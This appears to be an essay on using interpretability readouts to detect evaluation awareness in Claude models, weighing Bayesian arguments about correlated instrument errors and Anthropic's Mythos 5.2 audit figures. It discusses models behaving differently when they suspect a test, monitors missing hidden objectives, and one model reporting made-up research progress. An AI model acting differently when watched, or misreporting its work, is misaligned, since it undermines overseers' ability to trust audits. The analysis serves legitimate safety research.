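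The readout in this example is quite accurate. Given a representative run and an unrepresentative one, it would identify the unrepresentative run 85 per cent of the time, counting ties as half right. The Jacobian lens did worse in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), which tested how well several tools could predict a marker in the output of a specially prepared model. Given one response with the marker and one without, the lens identified the one with the marker 53 per cent of the time using Anthropic's words and 72 per cent using a longer list. These are medians over four sets of prompts, and with the longer list, results ranged from 52 to 82 per cent. If a readout flagged 60 per cent of unrepresentative runs and 40 per cent of representative ones, the probability of H after a pass would be 0.67 without a flag and 0.61 with one, both close to the 0.63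 without a readout.

The calculation also assumes that the readout detects recognition equally well in harmful and harmless models. Suppose it flags only 20 per cent of unrepresentative runs when the model is harmful, perhaps because harmful models represent their suspicions in some unfamiliar way. The probability of H after a pass with no flag is then 0.54 instead of 0.75, which is lower than it would be without the readout. Testers who wrongly assumed equal detection would therefore become more confident in H when they should become less confident.

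### When agreement adds support

Scientists usually trust a result more when different methods agree on it than when one method gives it repeatedly. Russo and Williamson's thesis relies on a similar idea, since evidence of correlation and evidence of mechanism tend to go wrong in different ways. But Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann showed in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments* (2002) that varied evidence is not always stronger.

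In their model, an instrument is either reliable, and always right, or unreliable, and gives answers at random. If an instrument gives the same answer twice, this is some evidence that it is not answering at random. Suppose an instrument has a probability ρ of being reliable and, if it is unreliable, reports a positive result with probability a whatever the truth. Two positive reports from one instrument then favour the hypothesis by

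(ρ + (1 − ρ)a²) / ((1 − ρ)a²)

and one positive report from each of two independent instruments favours it by

(ρ + (1 − ρ)a)² / ((1 − ρ)a)²

When ρ and a are both 0.2, the first ratio is 7.3 and the second is 5.1, so the repeated report is stronger evidence. This happens whenever (1 − ρ)(1 − a) is greater than 1/2, which means the instruments are probably unreliable and a random positive is fairly unlikely.

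In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (2013), François Claveau objected that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. Suppose an unreliable instrument has a 20 per cent chance of always reporting a positive result and an 80 per cent chance of never reporting one. A second report from the same instrument then leaves the ratio at 2.3, while two independent instruments still give 5.1. Claveau also found that making partly independent sources more independent does not always strengthen the evidence.

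Claveau's model fits tools for reading activations better than Bovens and Hartmann's does. The Jacobian lens always gives the same scores for the same activations, so repeating the reading cannot reveal a mistake. A second tool can, but only if it does not make the same mistake.

Suppose two readouts have the error rates in the safety example. If their errors are independent, two flags favour the hypothesis that the test is unrepresentative by 64 to 1. If half of each readout's false alarms come from a shared fault that sets off both readouts in 5 per cent of representative runs, two flags favour it by only about 12 to 1. The ratio cannot exceed 20 to 1, however many readouts with this fault agree. If all their errors are shared, a second flag adds no evidence.

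Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with natural language autoencoders, which produce sentences describing activations. The autoencoders had flagged unspoken test awareness at 198 of about 94,000 positions in transcripts of Opus 4.6. When a flagged position was paired with an unflagged one, the lens score was higher at the flagged position in about 85 per cent of pairs. Nanda thinks this supports both tools somewhat, but points out that both rely on how the model represents words, so they could share errors. The figure therefore measures agreement between the tools, and their accuracy could be lower.

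Evidence from outside both tools is more useful than agreement between them. When Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English message, the autoencoder showed something specifically Russian before the message mentioned vodka, but the lens did not. Researchers later found faulty training examples that supported the autoencoder, so the lens had probably missed something. Agreement between tools that read activations could not have shown this as clearly as the training data did.

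### Test awareness in Mythos 5.2

Anthropic used internal evidence in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the most capable of its recent models. An AI investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit of the model. A second model then scored, from 1 to 10, how strongly awareness of being tested had influenced the audited model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts linked this awareness to a particular choice or action. cheema reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

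Anthropic gave neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, which is why cheema found this measurement incomplete. Suppose 1,000 audits reveal misconduct in 10. If awareness of the test prevented misconduct in one in twenty of the 430 affected transcripts, there would have been about 32 cases without it. If awareness instead caused half of the observed cases, there would have been five. The 43 per cent figure is compatible with both possibilities, and also with awareness having affected choices unrelated to safety.

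The objection is fair, because the point of measuring test awareness is to learn how far to trust the audit. Awareness would do little harm if the model behaved the same way whether or not it thought it was being tested, as Anthropic's constitution for Claude encourages it to do. The scoring also relies on two AI models, which might wrongly link a choice to awareness. The experiment on Sonnet 4.5 had its uncertainties, but it did measure a change in behaviour. Anthropic could similarly rerun a sample of the Mythos 5.2 audits with test awareness suppressed, or with more realistic scenarios, and publish how the rate of misconduct changed.

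Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among other limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

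METR, an outside testing organisation, had earlier named this as its main concern about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Opus 4.6, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*. When asked whether it agreed that the model could not be hiding misaligned goals, METR said it was uncertain.

### Full explanations or useful checks

The blackmail test gives some support both to Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's shift towards practical tools and to Kästner and Crook's case for explaining whole systems.

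Those who favour useful checks can point out that Gurnee and colleagues needed only to find and change some activations related to one auxiliary assumption, without explaining how Sonnet 4.5 reads emails or plans its replies. Nanda's team also needed only 25 short texts to make a lens for Qwen 3.6 27B, a model with public weights. They repeated several of the main findings, although the experiments on poetry and arithmetic did not work.

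A check can also suggest an explanation that nobody had considered. An auditing agent gave Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results saying that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team and released unsafe models. The model did not mention these results and reported made-up research progress instead. While it was reading them, the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggested that it had taken them for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate it through text it was asked to read. Someone who saw only the answer might have thought that the model was protecting Anthropic. Nanda had not thought of the prompt injection explanation and was impressed, but he considers the lens better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them.

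The case for full explanations is that a check can easily miss what nobody thought to look for. The researchers chose their 28 words because they already suspected test awareness. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that a harmful behaviour could become so well practised that it no longer passes through the representations the lens can read. According to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), those representations account for less than 10 per cent of the variation in any layer's activations.

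A successful partial explanation can still leave out much of the mechanism. For example, when Sonnet 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in turn, along with "doubled". Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" in the activations changed the answer from 49 to 70, which is 21 × 3 + 7. But replacing the 4 or the 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition somewhere the lens could not read. Most of the influence on the answer passed through parts of the activations that the researchers had not named.

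For a narrow question, such as whether a model recognised a particular test, investigators need a check with known error rates more than a full explanation. A full explanation would be more useful for ruling out every kind of hidden objective, but it can't inform a decision to release a model next month if nobody can produce one by then. Meanwhile, investigators can report how much of a model's behaviour they have traced to parts they understand, as Gurnee and colleagues did for the arithmetic problem. If most of the behaviour runs through parts they can't read, finding nothing suspicious in the parts they can read is only weak evidence that the model is safe.
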